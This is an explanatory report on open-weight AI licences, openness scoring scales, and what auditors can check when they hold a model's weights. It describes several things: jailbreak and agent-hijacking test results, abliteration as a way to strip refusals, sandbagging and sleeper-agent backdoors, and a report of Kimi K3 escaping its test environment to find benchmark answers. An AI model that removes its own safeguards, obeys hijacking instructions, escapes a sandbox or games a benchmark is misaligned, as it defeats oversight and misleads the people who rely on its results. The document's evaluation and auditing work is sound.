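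Unlike Meta and Moonshot, BigScience didn't set a size threshold or exclude a region, so everyone gets the same terms. Users are free to study, modify and share BLOOM, but not to use it for any purpose they choose. Anyone who shares it must pass on the same use restrictions. For example, a hospital could use BLOOM to tidy up staff notes, but not to tell a patient what a blood test means.

The table compares legal permissions only.

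| Terms | Use for any purpose | Study | Modify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with notices |
| Llama 4 | No: banned uses, and some users excluded | Yes, except by removing safeguards | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the licence and Llama labels |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, except for large hosting businesses | Yes | Yes | Yes, but large hosts need an agreement to do so commercially |
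| BLOOM RAIL | No: 13 banned uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the bans attached |

### Whether restrictions are worth having

The safety argument for use restrictions is that they let a developer forbid harmful uses that no law forbids, and act against people who break the rules. Few countries have a law against letting a language model run a power grid, but Meta's policy forbids it, and an electric company with a legal department will probably comply. If the company doesn't, Meta can terminate its licence, and the company must then stop using the model and delete it. The argument is strongest for respectable organisations that might otherwise be careless.

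Preventing misuse doesn't justify every restriction in open-weight licences. User and revenue thresholds protect the developer's business, and a small company can misuse a model as badly as a large one. The 700-million-user clause in Meta's Llama licence is hard to explain as protection against misuse, although Meta's FAQ presents the whole licence as a balance between that protection and open access.

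Open-source advocates object to both kinds of restriction. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* summarises the OSI's definition as requiring that people can use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". Meta tells people to send an email if they are unsure whether their use is allowed. On the OSI's forum, a participant in the thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* said that excluding Europeans was reason enough to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

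Vague terms are another problem. Meta's policy bans disinformation under a heading about intentional deception, but its FAQ defines disinformation to include false information that misleads people even if nobody meant it to. A start-up whose chatbot sometimes gets tax rules wrong can't easily tell which reading applies. The licence also refers users to a web page where Meta keeps the latest version of the policy, so people could dispute whether a later edit binds those who downloaded the model earlier. This uncertainty mostly affects honest users, since people who intend harm are unlikely to consult the policy.

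### Enforcement after the weights are copied

Meta offered its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices but couldn't get the copies back. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta said its policy prohibited such use. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use of Llama as evidence that licence terms are often hard to enforce, and conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal restrictions on them. Smaller breaches are routine, and Lambert says that almost nobody complies with the requirement to display "Built with" labels.

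The first difficulty in enforcing a licence is detecting violations. According to Meta's FAQ, Meta can't see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model once someone has downloaded it. It therefore depends largely on other people to notice violations and report them to an email address it provides.

A developer that finds a breach still needs a legal claim. Since copyright may not cover weights, the developer may have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Under Meta's licence, any use of the model counts as agreement, but someone who got the file from a stranger and never saw the terms could dispute that. Lambert describes the Muse licence as unproven in court and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Even a successful claim might not help much, because a user who loses the licence must delete the model, but nobody outside can verify the deletion.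 The Llama 4 licence also gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, which is unlikely to deter a foreign military laboratory.

Moonshot's hosting clause is much easier to enforce, because hosting companies advertise. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at about Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices are consistent with the hosts paying Moonshot a share, but don't prove that they do. A developer can find and sue these companies, or a host that openly sells a banned service, but not someone running the model in private to write malware. Licences therefore protect a developer's revenue better than they protect the public from determined misuse.

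Changes to the model itself affect everyone who downloads the weights, whether or not they accept the licence. For example, Constantin reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro.

### A standard for open weights

"Open-weight" currently describes both Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, although Llama 4's licence contains pages of prohibitions and DeepSeek-R1's contains almost none. Schneier suggests calling models without public training data "open weights", but that name would still cover both unless someone also set rules for licence terms. A standard could, for instance, reserve the name for weights that anyone may use for any purpose. DeepSeek-R1 would meet that standard, but Llama 4, Kimi K3 and BLOOM would not.

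The OSI hasn't created a lower tier of this kind. In its 2026 essay, it welcomes open-weight releases but argues that they fall short of open source. This keeps pressure on developers to publish more, but a company that has only weights to offer has no recognised way to show that its terms, at least, are free.

In 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, published OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models. One agreement covers whatever weights, code, data or documentation the developer chooses to release, and it grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. Developers who use it don't have to guess whether weights count as software or which of these laws protects them. Users must keep the licence and any notices with the copies they pass on, and they lose their rights if they bring certain lawsuits claiming that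 the model infringes their own patents or copyrights. The licence places no conditions on the model's output, so developers who use that output to train a new model don't have to name it after the original.

OpenMDW is close to the licence Mitchell imagined when criticising the OSI. It would remove most of the legal uncertainty of custom terms, along with any contractual ban on harmful uses. It doesn't require developers to release any particular component, so a company can release only the weights under OpenMDW and keep everything else private.

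## Scales that grade openness part by part

A licence such as OpenMDW sets out what people may do with the parts of a model they receive, but not which parts those are. Several groups have therefore built scales that grade a release part by part. The scales give similar results for many models, but a model can rank near the top of one scale and get no rating at all on another.

### Why openness comes in degrees

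*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. Unlike the other levels in Solaiman's list, gradual release is a schedule. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion also planned a gradual release, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

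Solaiman argues for a gradient because each step towards openness involves a tradeoff. When a developer keeps a model closed, it keeps the power that comes with the model, and only its own staff can study it. Making the model downloadable lets outsiders do much better research, but the developer gives up much of its control over misuse. A yes-or-no label doesn't show where a release falls between these two options.

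Solaiman also divides what developers release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, parts that help people analyse its risks, such as training data and test results, and parts that help people replicate it, such as training code and settings. This grouping is looser than the ladder but probably more useful, since a developer can publish its training code and withhold its data, or the reverse. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) combine the two ideas in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, where they call openness composite, because a system has many parts, and gradient, because a developer can open each part fully, partly or not at all.

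### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) uses a checklist of 17 components and distinguishes completeness from openness, which most people conflate. Completeness is how many of the components a developer has released, and openness is whether a component's licence grants the four freedoms. A licence either grants them or doesn't, so only completeness comes in degrees. For this reason, White and colleagues say their framework isn't a gradient of openness.

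There are three classes, and each includes everything in the class below it. The last column of the table follows *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a talk by one of the framework's creators.

| Class | Required parts | What outsiders can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | Use, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
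| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Understand the training process and check the developer's test scores |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

A model card is a short document that describes a model's uses, results and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset. Sample outputs and some technical metadata are optional.

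Code needs an OSI-approved licence, and documents need an open content licence. White and colleagues regard weights as data and would prefer an open data licence, but they accept the usual software licences. Training data can come under any licence or none, which allows web text that other people hold the copyright to, much as Johnston proposed to the OSI.

BLOOM is "fully open" on Solaiman's gradient because BigScience published all its parts, but White and colleagues call it only source-available because its licence bans certain uses. By the same reasoning, Llama 4 and Kimi K3 get no class on White and colleagues' scale, whatever else their developers publish.

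A developer classifies its own model. It lists what it has released, matches the list to the components and checks each licence. It then enters the results in a web form called the Model Openness Tool, which returns a class and a badge. No central authority checks the answers, but anyone who thinks a developer has misdescribed a model can file a dispute. White and colleagues concede that the system depends on honest reporting.

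### The European Open Source AI Index

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, do the scoring themselves. For their 2024 study, they examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators described as open. They judged each system on 14 equally weighted dimensions, giving 1 point for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, and linked every judgement to public evidence.

They demonstrated the method on two text models whose makers had presented them as open. For BloomZ, a chat version of BLOOM, they found the training code, a detailed account of the training data, the fine-tuning data and peer-reviewed papers. For Llama 2, they found weights that required a consent form, scripts for running the model, and one sentence about "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

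Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. Developers most often held back data. They rarely shared the datasets or methods they had used for training and fine-tuning, and most systems in the bottom half came with only generic phrases about data. Peer-reviewed papers had become rare, replaced by company blog posts with tables of test scores. At the other end, the summary *How Open Are Open Models?* rates Ai2's OLMo 7B Instruct as open on 12 dimensions and partly open on one, which works out to 12.5 points out of 14.

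The study grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which still uses 14 dimensions:

- Five cover availability: the base model's training data, the fine-tuning data, the base weights, the finished model's weights and the training code.
- Six cover documentation: of the code, of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet (a structured description of the data).
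- Three cover access: a software package, an API and the licences.

Each dimension comes with a question, and some of the questions are demanding. The European Open Source AI Index's guidance counts a project as fully open on licences only if everything in it, including every data source and the training code, has an OSI-approved licence. The data questions are easier to satisfy. The index distinguishes four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. It accepts any one of the four, although it says each serves a different purpose (a list of sources, for example, mainly helps people check rights). A model can therefore score well on data even if nobody outside the company has seen the data. The Model Openness Framework requires the datasets themselves for Class I. The OSI doesn't require them, but it does ask for more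 than a list of sources.

In August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index team reviewed Lumo, an assistant that its maker, the Swiss company Proton, calls open source. The team found nothing open about it and called it the least open "open" assistant they had ever added to the index. In December 2025 the team reviewed Mistral 3, a family of models from the French company Mistral AI. They concluded that Mistral had filled a gap for powerful European models and helped with local control of data, but had failed to set a new standard for openness.

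### Olmo 3 and Mistral Large 3 on both scales

Mistral Large 3 is the largest model in that family, with 675 billion parameters, and its Apache 2.0 licence is as permissive as open-weight licences get. It is therefore a good test of how much the scales' scores depend on anything other than weights and licences. Olmo 3 is the natural fully open model to compare it with.

| Part | Model Openness Framework | European index | Olmo 3 | Mistral Large 3 |
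|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Class III | Two dimensions | Released | Released |
| Description of the data | Class III | One dimension | Released | None |
| Training code | Class II | One dimension | Released | Withheld |
| Base training data | Class I | One dimension | Released | No information |
| Fine-tuning data | Class I | One dimension | Released | No information |
| Data-preparation code | Class I | Not scored separately | Released | Withheld |
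| Intermediate checkpoints | Class I | Not scored separately | Released | None |

The entries on Mistral's data and weights come from the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page. For the code, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's general statement that it keeps its training logic and datasets proprietary. The index's remaining dimensions, such as papers, packages and APIs, count toward the total, but outsiders can learn little from them about how the company made the model.

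By the framework's written rules, Olmo 3 has the main parts that Class I requires. Its class would depend on its licences and on detailed requirements, such as White and colleagues' requirement to release the optimizer state, a record that lets someone resume training exactly where it stopped. Mistral Large 3 would not even reach Class III, because that class requires a data card and Mistral has given no information about its data. That result follows directly from the rules, though it seems harsh for a model that anyone may download and use for any purpose. Neither result is an official badge, since developers have to claim those themselves.

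The European Open Source AI Index adds up scores for each part of a model, and its results are similar. Its list of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries and appears to run from most to least open. Olmo 3 is fourth, behind YuLan-Mini from a Chinese university, the Swiss model Apertus, and BloomZ. Mistral Large 3 is 96th. OpenAI's gpt-oss is 61st and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 82nd, so a low rank is normal for a well-known open-weight model.

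The index ranks BloomZ third, but the Model Openness Framework would not give it any class because its weights carry BLOOM's restrictive licence. Someone who wants to study a model will probably find the index more useful, while a company lawyer will prefer the framework.

### Whether developers that release weights also disclose more

A developer can also reveal a good deal about a model without releasing any of it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this kind of disclosure. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including ones on the sources of the training data, the model's risks, and how many people use it. Releasing the weights earns one of the 100 points.

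The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall comes from a harder test, with 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five companies that released the weights of their main model outscored the eight that didn't, overall and in each of the index's three broad areas. The published figures imply an average of about 50 for the open developers and 35 for the closed ones. Most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the average for the open developers drops to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose weights far more people use, averaged 30 and all finished in the bottom half.

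The two groups also tend to disclose different things. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, while Anthropic earned 25% and Google and OpenAI earned none. On risks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60%, DeepSeek and Meta 20%, and Alibaba nothing. Open developers give up little by stating a model's size, since anyone can work it out from the weights, but outsiders learn what developers found when testing for dangers only if the developers choose to report it.

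Nearly every company scored worst on training data. Eight of the 13, including the open-weight developer AI21 Labs, earned no points for describing their data's properties. Only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

So releasing weights is at best a weak sign that a developer will be open about the rest. But five companies are a small sample, and Wan and colleagues leave out non-profits like Ai2, which would have raised the open group's average.

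Disclosure and release can also diverge for a single developer. IBM's Granite ranks only 71st on the European index, despite the company's near-perfect transparency score. The two teams looked at different versions of Granite, which may explain part of the gap. But Wan and colleagues also give credit for things the public can't download, so a company earns the point for training data access if some third party has access to the data.

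### Computing power and system prompts

Most of these scales are lists of files. In *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), the engineering researcher Parth Nobel and the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argue for a wider list. They describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to human labour, that different people control. Each component can be more or less open, and opening it can serve one policy goal while harming another. They therefore think lawmakers should decide how open they want each component to be, instead of asking whether a model is open.

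Computing power is a good example, because few people could afford to repeat Olmo 3's training even with every file. A government that wanted more people to rebuild models might do more by sharing a public supercomputer than by requiring another document. The Model Openness Framework gives some credit for publishing the code that ran the training cluster, but none for giving people time on a cluster. Wan and colleagues ask only for disclosure, and only two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing power their final training run used.

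System prompts, which don't come with the weights, are easy to publish and easy to overlook. White and colleagues exclude the components for serving a model to users. The European index records system prompts under its API dimension, where they share a score with something quite different. Wan and colleagues give a company one point if it publishes its default prompt for at least one product or channel.

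The drawback of the component view is that a table with a dozen or more rows and no total is hard to use. A school choosing a model or a journalist checking a press release wants a short answer, so scales add the rows into a total. Most objections to the scales concern this step.

### What a total hides

Scoring every component equally isn't neutral. Under the 2024 scoring, a peer-reviewed paper was worth as much as the entire base training data, and few auditors would agree that the two matter equally. Other scales have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a rival scale from a company that tests models, gives 3 points for downloadable weights and 2 for closed weights with an ordinary API. It also gives one extra point to a licence that permits commercial use if the licence doesn't require users to credit the developer. Moving from an API to downloadable weights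 therefore adds one point, the same as dropping the credit requirement from such a licence.

No single weighting of the attributes of openness will suit everyone. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe a survey in which music researchers rated some attributes, including code, model weights and documentation, as more essential than others. A copyright lawyer would presumably put the data first. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept this, and suggest weighting data or fine-tuning more heavily where those matter most. They also publish every judgement, so readers who dislike the total can calculate their own. This works well for researchers, who will read the individual judgements, but it does little for people who see only the ranking.

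The ranking can badly mislead people choosing a model. Llama 4 is 86th on the European index, ten places above Mistral Large 3. A developer in Berlin who picked the higher-ranked model would get a licence that gives Europeans no basic rights, and would pass over one that permits almost anything. The index isn't wrong about either model. Llama 4 presumably earned enough points elsewhere to outweigh its licence, but those points don't help that developer.

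The Model Openness Framework avoids this because publishing one part can't make up for withholding another, but it can put releases of very different value in the same class. A developer that published all its training data but no test data would stay in Class III, alongside one that had published only a data card, even though an auditor would find the first release far more useful.

Graded scores are harder to use in law, because a regulator has to decide whether a developer gets an exemption. A pass mark can turn any score into a yes or a no. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider dividing the range into bands, like the EU's energy labels, or into two halves, but call the two-way split a gross oversimplification. A pass mark also encourages developers to collect the easiest points. A company could publish a preprint, a software package and good code documentation while keeping its data secret.

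The scores also don't fully match the results of a yes-or-no test. Of the five models that passed the OSI's trial of its definition, four are among the top 21 on the European list. The fifth, LLM360's CrystalCoder, appears to be listed as Crystal, which ranks 111th.

A law can avoid a pass mark by naming the parts it requires and their licence terms, as the OSI and the Model Openness Framework do. The detailed scales would still help by listing parts to choose from and showing who has released them. Lawmakers would have to decide which parts matter for the law's purpose, and somebody would then have to check them. Self-reported classes are a weak basis for a legal benefit because developers have an incentive to overstate openness. Checking from outside is slow. The transparency index took its team a year for 13 companies, and pairs of trained scorers initially disagreed on 138 of the 1,300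 judgements.

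## What outsiders can check with the weights alone

Someone who has a model's weights can check the model itself without asking the company for anything, whereas the transparency index's scorers checked what companies had disclosed about their models.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box tests can show that a model misbehaves, but are a poor way to find out why or to rule out misbehaviour that nobody has triggered yet. Besides black-box and white-box access, the paper describes "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer made and deploys the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access, but not outside-the-box access.

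### What a private copy adds

A researcher who tests a model through an API sends every question to the developer, who can log the questions, notice the audit, close the account or retire the model before the test is finished. The developer can't do any of this when the researcher runs a downloaded copy, so secret test questions stay secret from the company being tested. The download also comes without the company's filters and system prompt, so the researcher knows that any refusal came from the model.

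Running a private copy of a very large model is expensive. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests the security firm ran on its own copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per weight, the weights would fill the memory of about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. A researcher who can't afford that can rent access from a hosting company, but then the host sees the questions.

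A downloaded model also stays the same. Two laboratories can compare digital fingerprints of their copies to confirm they have the same model. If their results differ, they can rule out a change by the developer as the cause. Answers still vary from run to run because models usually choose each token partly at random, so careful testers repeat each test and report a margin of error.

With the weights, a researcher can also train the model further. A model that refuses a task or does it badly may still have the ability, and further training can bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on good answers to prompts without the password. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the full ability. Tests of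 dangerous abilities should include this step, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. By contrast, a developer that offers fine-tuning only through an API can refuse to train the model on malware.

Finally, a researcher can look inside the model while it runs. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes attacks more efficient, because the researcher can calculate which change to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. The researcher can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models and found that refusals depended on one pattern in these numbers. Erasing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them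 refuse harmless ones. People now erase the pattern to remove refusals from downloaded models, a method known as abliteration.

Few behaviours have such a neat explanation so far. A researcher can learn something from finding a suspicious pattern in the activations, but can't conclude much from finding none.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the company's API.

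NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how DeepSeek and American models performed on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

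The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker gives an AI agent instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those using the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

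NIST announced these results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so a sceptical reader may want to see them checked independently. Anyone, including DeepSeek, can download R1-0528 and repeat the public tests. They can't repeat the private ones, because the secrecy that keeps developers from tuning their models to a benchmark also keeps critics from examining it.

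### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes CAISI's method in more detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's API. It used a compressed version with eight bits per weight instead of sixteen, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check its setup for mistakes, CAISI first reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on two benchmarks. It had made a similar check in May for DeepSeek V4 Pro, when it estimated that American models led Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

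To combine scores from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing known as item response theory. It assigns each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI chose the capability and difficulty values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

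The table shows some of the scores behind those estimates, as percentages. An exploit is an attack that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported problems in real programs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
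| CTF Archive Diamond (public) | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

The safeguard results were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks, each up to 300 messages long. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

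In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no added filters. This reflects what users get, but it doesn't compare the models without filters. CAISI also didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It says that people can remove them, and that its results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused. CAISI benefited from having a private, fixed copy, but it didn't retrain the model to find its limits, and it reports nothing about the model's activations.

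### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be its joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute, published on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had released K3 a week earlier but hadn't yet published the weights. K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall cyber estimate for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

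K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network was easier to attack than most real ones, since it had no active defenders and was designed to have a way through. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

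The 24% figure for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4% CAISI reported two weeks earlier. The published weights hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the testing setup or chance. With a hosted model, the difference could also come from a quiet update by the developer.

The UK AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were public. Private companies can also test published weights without an invitation from the developer. Irregular, a private firm, found that K3 was good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack, often by adapting publicly known techniques. In October, Irregular tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled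 tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Training data and leaked test questions

Outsiders can't learn much from any of these tests about how a developer made its model. A researcher can sometimes get a model to reproduce a long passage from its training data, which is good evidence that the passage was there. Failing to get the passage is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models can't reproduce most of their training data. The researcher can also calculate the probability a model assigns to a given text. But a high probability may mean that the text was in the training data, that the data included many quotations from it, or just that the text is easy to predict.

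Leaked test questions are a particular worry because training on them makes a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can check for this by comparing a model's scores on public and private tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that no developer could have trained on.

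The scores in the table are suspicious but ambiguous. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and 36 on the private one, but its gap with Opus 4.8 grows only from 12 points to 19, an increase within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public questions in training, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at rewriting programs. Someone with the training data could search it for the questions.

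A model can also find answers during a test. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a public hacking puzzle by looking up the solution online. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers on the internet. Evaluators can read the record of a test and discard such results, but the record doesn't show what the model learned in training.

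### Outputs from other companies' models

Developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak results on exploits, but outsiders can't confirm this hypothesis from K3's weights.

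If a model writes like ChatGPT, or introduces itself as ChatGPT, its training data probably included ChatGPT's answers, but the developer may not have put them there on purpose. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek adds that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it didn't intentionally include those answers in the last part of that training. A model trained on such pages could closely resemble one whose developer deliberately collected the same answers through an API. The company whose model was copied may have better evidence, because its account records can show who requested millions of answers.

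### Hidden behaviour

A developer, or someone who tampered with its data, could also plant a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to find it by luck or detect traces of it in the activations. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The problem can also arise in models from other countries and without sabotage. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

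Weights give an auditor more ways to search for a backdoor, but finding nothing doesn't guarantee that there isn't one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. Under the same assumptions, the trainer of some simple kinds of network can also hide the backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights.

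These assumptions are worth rechecking because AI has become useful for attacking cryptography. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026), reported that an Anthropic team had used Claude to break cryptographic algorithms. The result about testing outputs requires only that one secure digital signature method exists, so breaking particular algorithms doesn't overturn it. The result about inspecting weights is more vulnerable because it assumes that a few specific mathematical problems are hard. Refuting that assumption would require an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of those problems, and merely beating exponential time isn't enough. No such algorithm appears to be known as of December 2026, so the assumptions seem to stand, although nobody has proved them. If they did fail, auditors could detect the backdoors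 in that proof but would still lack a reliable way to find one in a large language model.

### Moonshot's claim about hacking data

Moonshot AI's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test case because outsiders can check only part of it. The company says the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. The company says it traced the rise to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It says it removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

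Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, with three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The scores come from two different versions of the model, so nobody outside Moonshot saw a drop.

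Outsiders don't have Moonshot's test, but they can measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by running it on ExploitBench or on fresh flaws they find themselves. They can also check the claim that it is much stronger than K3, because both models are available for download. This comparison would be useful because K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's test but achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Moonshot's tasks may be easier, or the hints and extra attempts may help a great deal. In either case, K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't mean that it can break into 81% of systems.

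Moonshot hasn't released the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders can't confirm that the cuts lowered the score at all. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Moonshot's published scores, including 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, though a larger test could give the same percentages. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the data was removed, which could easily be chance. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for the ten-task difference between K3.1 Pro and K3.

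Outsiders also can't tell from the weights whether Moonshot removed the data. If a researcher got K3.1 Pro to recite a known exploit word for word, that wouldn't prove the company had left the data in. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the text could have come from K3's original training. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published K3's weights and code but not its training datasets, so outsiders can't search them for the exploit. If the researcher found no such text, Moonshot might have removed it, or the model might never have memorised it.

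A researcher could still fine-tune K3.1 Pro on a small set of worked exploits and test it again to see how easily the cuts can be undone. If its score rose sharply, the cuts would offer little protection against anyone willing to do the same, whether or not Moonshot's account is accurate. Moonshot could let an outside evaluator check the comparison by running both versions privately, without publishing the more capable one. The evaluator would also need the training data from before and after filtering to confirm what Moonshot removed.

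## What training data and code add to an audit

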